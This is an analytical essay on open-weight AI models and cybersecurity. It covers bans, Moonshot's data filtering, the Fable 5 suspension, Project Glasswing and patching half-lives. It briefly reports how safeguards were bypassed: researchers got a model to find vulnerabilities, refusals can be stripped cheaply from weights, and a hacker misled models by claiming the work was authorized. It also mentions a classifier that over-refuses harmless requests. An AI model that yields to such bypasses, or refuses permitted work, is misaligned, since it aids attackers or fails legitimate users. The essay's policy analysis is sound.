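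A ban might also face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Under the Third Circuit's test for gun files, the government could argue that weights are not protected speech because people run them and almost never read them. But a researcher who publishes weights for colleagues to study has a better claim to be communicating something than a company selling access to a chatbot.

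The United States had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, including limits on government purchases and technical defenses against distillation. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

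### What a national ban could reach

American law could force Hugging Face to take down K3 and stop American cloud companies from offering it as a service. This would matter to casual users, most of whom would need a company to run K3 for them because it is too large for ordinary computers. The government could also forbid businesses from putting the model in their products. Large companies would mostly obey, as DVD player manufacturers did.

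A ban could not delete copies abroad or prevent foreign companies from running them. A ransomware gang in a country that ignored the ban would lose at most a convenient American host. Sanctions would make it harder to pay Moonshot or sign a contract with it, but someone with a downloaded copy doesn't need to do either. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication only if they apply at the right chokepoints.

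American companies generally need a license to export controlled goods to a firm on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is on the list but has still published increasingly capable models. Restricting a developer's supplies may slow its work on new models, but it doesn't affect copies of models already released.

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends on what it is supposed to prevent. A ban on commercial use targets the right people if the worry is that American companies will depend on a Chinese model or that the model contains hidden flaws. But if the worry is that foreign hackers will use K3 against American hospitals, the ban mostly restricts people who were never going to do that, and it could deny the hospitals' defenders a cheap tool for checking their own software.

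### The House committees' report

A congressional report that November was mainly about dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months investigating how American companies use them. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

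The committees compared the models to equipment that American phone networks bought from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. Congress later created a $5 billion program to remove it. The committees expected models to be harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from. Replacing the model could then take months.

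Smalley reports that the committees made 12 recommendations, including that the United States should

- fund or organize an American effort to build competitive open-weight models;
- set a standard for recording where a model came from, and require an AI "bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
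- test Chinese models systematically.

These measures restrict how K3 is used, so they can work even if copies of it still circulate. The bill of materials would also help with ordinary defects. If researchers found a serious flaw in a popular open-weight model, many companies would struggle to work out which of their products contained it, just as the NHS did not know before WannaCry which of its trusts had installed the patch. However, dishonest suppliers could leave a model off the list, and a renamed copy may be hard to recognize.

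An American alternative might reduce companies' use of Chinese models more than a ban would. The committees found that businesses choose these models for their price, performance and ease of modification, and that no American open-weight model competes on price and performance. But an American alternative would do little about misuse, because a capable open-weight model would give hackers another substitute for K3 and could not be recalled either.

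The comparison with Huawei also has a weakness, because neither Moonshot nor Beijing can switch off a copy of K3 that runs on an American company's own servers. Chinese developers can change the terms for future versions, and the committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If that access were restricted, the company would lose new versions and support but keep the model it had.

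### Leaving hacking out of K3.1 Pro

Moonshot itself took a different approach with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it introduced the model in late October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the text the model learned from and from the practice tasks used later in training, but had kept general coding skills. The weights became public in early November.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A similar version trained without the filtering precautions scored 90.5 percent. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still succeeded at most tasks.

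According to Moonshot, K3.1 Pro outperformed K3 despite the filtering. General coding ability apparently carries over to hacking, so removing the obvious material leaves much of the skill. Filtering might have had a larger effect on the hardest attacks than an average score shows, and Moonshot designed the test itself.

Filtering still has an advantage over training a model to refuse. People with the weights can remove refusals, and the House committees estimate that doing so for Zhipu's newest model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Removing refusals exposes abilities the model already has, but an attacker must teach the model any ability it never learned, which takes suitable data and an unknown amount of extra work. Moonshot could measure that work by retraining K3.1 Pro on public hacking material and reporting what it costs to get back to 90.5 percent.

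The change had no effect on copies of K3, which people can still run and modify. But by Moonshot's account, an attacker would have little reason to prefer K3, because its filtered successor is better at hacking. The filtering only limited how much danger the new release added.

Moonshot said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. This standard permits an open-weight model to be as good at hacking as the best hosted model, even if the hosted one has safeguards and a provider watching for misuse. The standard also loosens whenever another company advances the frontier. By September, Zhipu's newest model had reportedly come close to a restricted American one at writing exploits.

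Filtering hinders defenders as well as attackers, because both have to find a vulnerability before they can repair or exploit it. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect old software that gets little attention. Filtering presumably made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at this.

China might eventually require such precautions. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. The proposal was still a draft, and it isn't clear how it would apply to a general-purpose model. But the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, which an American ban on using the model can't do.

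### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two hosted versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, so they could find software weaknesses before attackers did.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, as explained in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

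The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to detect the technique. The classifier blocked it in more than 99 percent of cases, and blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

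The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Users could not refuse the new classifier, but they could have kept the old copy of an open-weight model.

The withdrawal worked as a recall, but it may have prevented little harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used any of several other models to do what the Amazon researchers had demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its tests covered only the reported technique. The government may have worried that a broader bypass would expose abilities that other models lacked, though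 Anthropic says nobody had found such a bypass.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The timing does not establish that, because the government lifted the order after Anthropic had added the classifier and promised government testers earlier access, so officials may have got what they wanted.

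Nobody seems to have calculated users' losses from the withdrawal. *Total Recall*, by the market research company Forrester, suggests that businesses suffered little because few had built anything important on a model that had been out for three days. A suspension after a year could be much worse. The losses were probably more serious for the organizations using Mythos 5 to find flaws, since they went at least two weeks without it while attackers could keep working.

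Some problems continued after July 1. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), published by DeepLearning.AI, also describes complaints about restricted answers to basic biology questions. Users objected to new limits on Fable 5 usage too, but those limits may have been unrelated to the order.

The order also drew complaints from outside the United States. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes Carns, a British member of Parliament, who objected that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting. While both models were still unavailable, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was winning praise in Silicon Valley for matching Opus 4.8 at some long, multi-step tasks,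 according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). There is no count of users who switched because of the order, but anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2, whether a hospital or a criminal, could have kept using it whatever the US government decided.

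## Patching before open-weight models catch up

Defenders had a month to prepare for the 2017 EternalBlue leak because Microsoft had already published a patch, MS17-010. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a similar head start against AI models that are good at hacking. It let selected organizations use one such model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The best open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the best hosted ones on hacking tests. That is longer than the month defenders had in 2017, but defenders now have far more flaws to fix. By November, open-source projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

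### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* names Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services among the roughly 50 organizations that got access through Project Glasswing. These organizations searched their own software, while Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

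Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that other companies will soon have equally capable models. If one of them released such a model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organizations to the program (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it merged the program with another one for security professionals, creating three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

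In March 2017 defenders had one important patch to install, which Microsoft had already written. The Glasswing partners had to find the flaws, write the patches and get their customers to install them. They also didn't know how long they had, because their head start would end whenever attackers got a comparable model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the lag by matching a new open-weight model with an older hosted model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

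It first gave them 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest normally required an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

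The institute also ran each model ten times on the simulated 32-step network attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking even when it was new. The four-to-seven-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

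The open-weight models were also cheaper to run.

| What the price covers | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| One run of the network attack | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |

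These are estimates from the developers' advertised prices. The institute ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed. V4-Pro also got less far in the network attack, so its low price per run does not mean a low price per successful attack. But an attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, which matters if an occasional success is enough.

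Newer tests suggest a similar lag, although its size depends on the measure. UK AISI and CAISI did not express Kimi K3's lag in months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* uses a set of long hacking scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025. Hosted models first solved some of them in early 2026, and K3 did the same that July, at most about half a year later. The gap in reliability is larger, since K3 completed the network attack far less often than the best hosted models.

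UK AISI cautioned against using its figures to predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance. If the lag in those figures applied, a comparable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November 2026. By September, Zhipu's newest model had reportedly come close to a restricted American model at writing exploits. If that American model was Mythos Preview, the lag on this one skill was about five months, and most of the time defenders had to patch before open-weight models caught up has passed.

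For some flaws, defenders may never have had much of a head start over open-weight models. Schneier on Security notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Reproducing a known result is easier than finding it first, but attackers who build good software around an ordinary model may be closer to Mythos Preview's capabilities than the test scores suggest.

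### Found but not fixed

Within about a month and a half, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. A company like Mozilla can assign its own staff to the repairs, but nobody outside the partner companies can count all of their patches. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's public record omits them.

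The record does cover the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), which tracks each stage of the work. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the May figures for reports and patches.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
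| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Projects patched about 100 a month over this period. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

People have to check each possible flaw, report it, and write and test a patch. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably counts only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic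 had reported were still open.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher account. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the detailed list behind the dashboard, just 15 more than in September. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from the 421 noted in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) to 629. Anthropic has not reconciled the two counts. A likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic leaves a flaw's details out of the ledger until the time allowed for fixing it in private has run out. If so, 629 is the better estimate of patches written, and 217 is closer to the number that outsiders can check.

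VulnCheck also cites about 1,670 duplicates in the ledger as evidence that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings, so the duplicates don't show that anyone else found the flaws.

The criticism of the reports' quality is stronger. Of the flaws in the ledger with ratings from both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside reviewers confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they checked, but that figure includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers don't plan to fix. It excludes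 the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without outside review. Some reports in the backlog are therefore not worth acting on, but maintainers have to read them to find out which.

The growth in known vulnerabilities extends well beyond Glasswing. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the standard public catalog by November 9 and credited Anthropic with only 442 of them. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported about a week later that the total had passed 100,000 and attackers were still exploiting about 1.4 percent. If that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

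Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, or about 0.5 percent. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but the number would also be low if flaws were patched before attackers found them.

### What a patch tells an attacker

A patch protects the machines that have it, but it also helps attackers target the ones that don't. An attacker can compare the software before and after the update to work out what was wrong with the old version. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks for each flaw, which gave users time to install the update.

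In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do. They gave the models recent patches and no internet access, then ran each exploit the models wrote against the unpatched software to see whether it worked. For Firefox, they also checked that the exploit failed on the patched version.

- From 18 patches for Firefox, Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, the first in under an hour. Opus 4.8, the next best model, produced two.
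- From 21 patches for Windows, it also produced eight, at an average cost of about $2,000. None of the other models produced any, although most could make the unpatched system crash.

The exploits were not complete attacks. The Firefox exploits worked against one component of the browser running on its own, and the Windows exploits worked only if the attacker could already run programs on the machine. Anthropic had also turned off the models' safeguards. Anthropic can keep them on for its customers, but users of an equally capable open-weight model could remove any safeguards it had.

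Even fast updates may be too slow if an exploit takes only hours to develop. Firefox's code is public, and the fixes in the test appeared there a median of 19 days before the versions containing them reached users. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90 percent of an organization's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Hospitals with equipment that only the manufacturer can update will take much longer.

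Xiao and colleagues contrast these results with WannaCry, which struck 59 days after MS17-010. The comparison is misleading because WannaCry's makers had a leaked exploit, so they did not have to work backward from the patch. A better comparison is Mandiant's 2020 finding, which they also cite, that 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit. If a model like Mythos Preview had been public in March 2017, an attacker might have built something like EternalBlue from the patch, and defenders' head start would have begun to run out the day Microsoft published it.

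Releasing patches faster helps only if users install them faster. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy program of the Aspen Institute, reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers are known to be exploiting has risen from 32 days to 43.

Anthropic is also shortening the time it gives maintainers before it publishes a flaw. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that the change takes effect in 2027 and that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. If attackers would find it within weeks anyway, long secrecy mostly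 keeps users from protecting themselves. The shorter deadline is a risk when attackers wouldn't find the flaw on their own, because publishing it before an overworked volunteer has fixed it gives them a target.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that defenders protect themselves before attackers get a comparable model:

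chance that defenders are first = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*)*w*))

Here *m* is the yearly rate at which defenders put their protection in place, *s* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *w* is the head start in years. A rate of 2 means an average wait of half a year. The expression exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

The formula describes a race with a time limit. The chance that defenders have not finished by time *t* is exp(−*mt*), so their chance of finishing in a very short period after *t* is *m* × exp(−*mt*) times the length of that period. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at *t* is exp(−*st*). Multiplying the last two chances and adding up the results from time 0 to *w* gives the formula. Its first part, *m*/(*m* + *s*), is the chance that defenders would win without a time limit, and the second part is the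 chance that at least one side finishes within the limit.

With *m* = 2, *s* = 0.95 and a six-month head start, defenders finish first about 52 percent of the time. With a one-month head start, that falls to about 15 percent. The table varies *m* and the head start and keeps *s* at 0.95. Commey's main values are 2.5 for *m* and 0.95 for *s*.

| Average time to deploy protection | 1 month's head start | 6 months | 12 months | No limit |
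|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (*m* = 2) | 15% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 4.8 months (*m* = 2.5) | 18% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 3 months (*m* = 4) | 27% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Starting from six months and *m* = 2, doubling the head start raises the chance from 52 to 64 percent, but doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 74 percent. Faster deployment helps more here because a longer head start also gives attackers more time to find a substitute.

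In Commey's model, *w* ends when the developer releases its own model to everyone. A rival's open-weight model is a substitute, so UK AISI's lag of four to seven months should be used to estimate *s* rather than *w*. If Anthropic never releases its weights and comparable open-weight models take five and a half months on average to appear, *w* has no limit and *s* is about 2.2. With *m* = 2, defenders then finish first about 48 percent of the time.

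*m* appears to be much lower for open-source software, based on Anthropic's figures. From May to November, roughly 3,000 reported flaws were awaiting a patch at any time, and projects patched 532 in 164 days, a yearly rate of about 0.4. With *s* at 0.95 and a six-month head start, the chance of finishing first falls to about 15 percent, counting only the time to write the patch. The rate for serious flaws is probably higher, since by May projects had patched 14 percent of those, compared with 6 percent of all reported flaws.

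Commey calls the inputs illustrative, and nobody has measured *s*. The formula also assumes that

- both rates stay constant, so a machine that has gone unpatched for a year is as likely to get the patch next month as a new one;
- the two sides' timing is independent;
- one typical deployment can stand for all defenders, and the protection works;
- attackers either have an adequate substitute or don't, and nobody leaks the model from a selected organization.

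The experiments with published patches undermine the assumption of independence, because each patch can also help attackers. The assumption of constant rates also understates how long slow organizations stay exposed. Many machines get an update within days, but some never do, and a worm can spread through those alone.

### Small operators and open models

Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie object that 50 large companies cannot represent everyone who needs protection. Medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' software differ from the widely used code that AI models handle best, so Mythos Preview may miss flaws in these systems unless a specialist guides it. An attacker with the right expertise could provide that guidance, while a hospital's engineers have no access to the model.

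Small operators get some of the benefit without access to the models. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a village clinic receives the same update as a bank. Anthropic's opt-in service also regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models, free of charge. Neither helps much with specialized equipment, and a scan can produce more reports than a small project can check. Aspen Digital argues that Washington has concentrated on restricting models, while operators of critical infrastructure need tools, training and help judging the results.

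Another objection is that open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after hosted models had refused. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) considers it impossible to keep dangerous models from criminals and favors putting the effort into securing systems. Uren describes a hacker of questionable skill who broke into at least 14 companies with two older hosted models, mostly by telling the models that the work was authorized. A head start on patching against Mythos Preview would not have helped those companies.

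But the same case shows why delay can still be useful. A capable model did much of the work for someone who apparently could not have done it alone, and such people are the least able to steal a better model or develop their own. In Commey's model, too, restricting an AI model does little to a spy agency that already has a substitute and may hurt small defenders who don't, but it can hold back unskilled attackers. A restriction can also provide time to secure systems, even if it is certain to fail eventually.

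Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights immediately with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them. Giving defenders a head start before a public release was best in 31 percent, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18 percent, and releasing the weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions. Choosing a policy for a real model would require records of how long selected defenders take to get from first access to installed patches, but Anthropic's dashboard doesn't track what happens after a patch is released.

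## How fast a dangerous release loses its harmful value

Patches and better alternatives can make a released file less dangerous even if every copy survives. The EternalBlue exploit lost most of its targets on the open internet within about five years. The files for 3D-printed guns became more dangerous because people improved the designs. An AI model can become less dangerous as newer models give attackers alternatives, or more dangerous if better training data and tools make it more capable than it was at release.

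### Targets, users and added harm

The harmful value of a file is the harm it can still add at a given time, beyond what its substitutes allow. It is the product of three quantities:

harmful value = exposed targets × users × added harm

Exposed targets are the machines or people the file still works against. Users are the people able and willing to do harm with it. Added harm is how much more damage an average user can do to an average target with the file than with the best substitute. If any of these falls to zero, the file is harmless.

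The number of vulnerable computers, the number of users and the added harm can also rise. A patched computer becomes vulnerable again if somebody installs an old version of the program, as Dumitraș (2015) points out. The number of users grows when someone publishes simple instructions. Added harm grows when a substitute disappears. After Polymer80 stopped selling gun kits, for example, files for printing a frame became more useful to anyone who would have bought a kit.

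The formula is a rough guide, more useful for judging whether a danger is growing or shrinking than for predicting losses. Doubling the number of users does not double the damage if they are all trying to infect the same machines, as Mirai's operators were, and one person with a worm can reach a large share of the exposed machines.

Suppose an exploit works on one million machines, and this number halves every year as people patch or replace them. After *t* years, 1,000,000 × (1/2)^*t* machines are still exposed, which is 250,000 after two years. A file that doesn't target something people can patch does not lose harmful value this way. The table shows how much of each file's harmful value would remain after two years.

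| File | Exposed targets | Users | Added harm | Harmful value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit, same number of users | 25% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Exploit, twice as many users | 25% | 200% | 100% | 50% |
| Unpatchable file, same number of users | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unpatchable file, twice as many users | 100% | 200% | 100% | 200% |
| Unpatchable file, twice as many users, close substitute | 100% | 200% | 10% | 20% |

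In the last row, a substitute has made the file much less important, but nobody is safer, because people who want to do harm can now use either one.

### Before and after a flaw becomes public

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) measured how long software flaws stay secret. Its data came from a private group whose members were active in the legal and semi-legal exploit trade, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. The group held more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

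These figures roughly fit a constant risk of exposure, about one in seven each year. If the risk is constant, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is about as likely to be exposed in the next year as a newly found one. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for more than five years, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). That is not unusual by RAND's figures.

RAND's study tracks exploits only until the flaw becomes public, so it does not show how long an exploit stays dangerous after a leak. But it suggests that skilled attackers can recover quickly from losing one. They needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, Federal Times reported, so a group with another flaw in reserve could have a replacement within weeks.

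In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) compared attacks before and after software flaws became public. They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had exploited a flaw while it was still secret. They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011. Attacks on these flaws lasted 312 days on average before the flaws became public, and for 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

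Once the flaws were public, attacks increased between 2-fold and 100,000-fold. Some of this increase may come from a change in measurement, because the study counted downloads of malicious files before publication and antivirus detections afterward. But the number of different malicious files also increased at least 183-fold, and Bilge and Dumitras thought this was mainly because other malware had started reusing the exploits.

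Publishing a flaw reduces an exploit's harmful value by letting people protect themselves, but it also increases that value by letting more people attack. The number of attackers can grow much faster than the number of exposed machines falls. The NSA tools, for example, were used for quiet spying before the leak and in the WannaCry attack after it.

Bilge and Dumitras could not say how long the danger lasts, because 58 percent of the antivirus signatures linked to the flaws were still detecting attacks when their study ended. They therefore considered it meaningless to calculate a half-life for the attacks. A half-life makes more sense for exposed machines, which researchers can at least try to count.

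### How quickly people patch

Patching tends to start fast and then slow down. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) reports that between 24 and 55 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software that many websites used. Two days after the announcement the share had fallen to 11 percent, but after that it took about a month to halve each time, and 3 percent were still vulnerable after 60 days.

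Most flaws get less attention than Heartbleed. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, used an average half-life of about 100 days, based on earlier research. They assumed that the same fraction of the remaining machines gets the patch each day, which gives

share still unpatched after *t* days = exp(−*t*/144).

By this formula, 82 percent of machines are still unpatched after four weeks and 8 percent after a year.

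In more recent data, patching starts faster and has a longer tail. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records from Qualys, which checks its customers' networks for flaws. The records cover flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to have been exploited. In 2025, 35 percent of cases (roughly, one flaw on one machine) were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent had no prospect of a fix soon.

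The two figures are inconsistent with a constant half-life. If 35 percent remain after 28 days, the half-life is about 19 days, and almost nothing should be left after a year. The 9 percent must be machines that routine patching hardly reaches, such as equipment that only the manufacturer can update.

This tail matters more as time passes. If 90,000 of the million machines in the earlier example never get the patch and the number of others still exposed halves every year, 317,500 machines are exposed after two years, not far above the 250,000 in the earlier example. After ten years about 91,000 are exposed, compared with fewer than 1,000 if every machine followed the half-life.

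Qualys sells patching tools and has an interest in showing that manual patching cannot keep up. The date of CISA's listing can be a poor starting point, too. According to Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144*, the agency listed the EternalBlue flaw only on February 10, 2022, almost five years after Microsoft's patch. But Abbasi's explanation for the slowdown is plausible. The typical time from finding a case to fixing it stayed at nine days, while the number of cases rose by 78 percent in a year, to 527 million.

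AI probably did not cause that slowdown, because the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). But AI is likely to make the problem worse. Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 flaws in July 2026 alone, and Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) warns that organizations may have only hours to install a patch before attacks begin. Lohn and Jackson concluded in 2022 that installing patches faster could matter more than automating the writing of patches or exploits.

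Installing a patch does not always remove the flaw from a computer, either. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues studied how vulnerable code spreads when several programs share it. Schneier's *Research on Patch Deployment* describes one such flaw, which affected both Adobe Flash Player and Adobe Reader. The two programs were updated separately, so someone who had updated only one was still exposed through the other.

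### EternalBlue after 2017

The number of machines exposed to EternalBlue fell steeply after WannaCry, but attackers kept trying to use it. In June 2017, a month after the outbreak, Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* counted 91,081 vulnerable machines on the open internet. In July 2022, *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) found 5,565 using Shodan's data. This is a 94 percent fall in five years, or a half-life of about 15 months.

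Neither count includes machines behind firewalls. Some of the 5,565 were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attacks, though Kopriva thought they were probably well under half. Rapid7 (2019) explains that some unpatched machines disappeared from the scans because internet providers had blocked the type of traffic that EternalBlue uses.

Other machines disappeared because their owners replaced them. *How quickly do we patch?* (Kopriva, 2025) tracked many known flaws over 30 months and found that the number of exposed systems usually fell slowly and then leveled off. The sharper drops came when organizations retired products that had reached the end of their support. If the same happened with EternalBlue, its half-life depends partly on how long people keep old computers.

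SC Magazine reported a much higher figure from 2019, when the security company ESET found a million internet-connected machines still using the oldest version of SMB, the file-sharing system that EternalBlue attacks. But that count includes machines that may have been patched, since the patch doesn't require giving up the old version. In Shodan's 2017 scan, 96 percent of 2.3 million file-sharing services supported the old version, while only 4 percent were vulnerable to EternalBlue.

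Counts of attempted attacks showed a different trend from counts of exposed machines. ESET found that attackers were using EternalBlue against hundreds of thousands of people a day and that attempts had risen substantially in 2019, according to NetSec.news. Rapid7's honeypots also recorded an overall rise after 2017, but a decline in the first months of 2019. ESET's security software runs on customers' computers, so it may detect a worm spreading inside an office that honeypots on the open internet would miss.

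Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports that in 2019 its products detected WannaCry almost four times as often as all other ransomware combined. A detection usually means that security software caught the malware, so these figures do not measure how many attacks succeeded. Attempts can stay common long after most vulnerable machines are gone, because scanning is automatic and takes almost no effort, and a criminal still gains from finding 100 unpatched machines among a million patched ones.

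Some unpatched machines were inside companies, where internet scans could not find them. EternalBlue was still among the weaknesses that the security consultancy Lares encountered most often in late 2019 and early 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Parting Shots (Q2 2020 Issue)* (2020).

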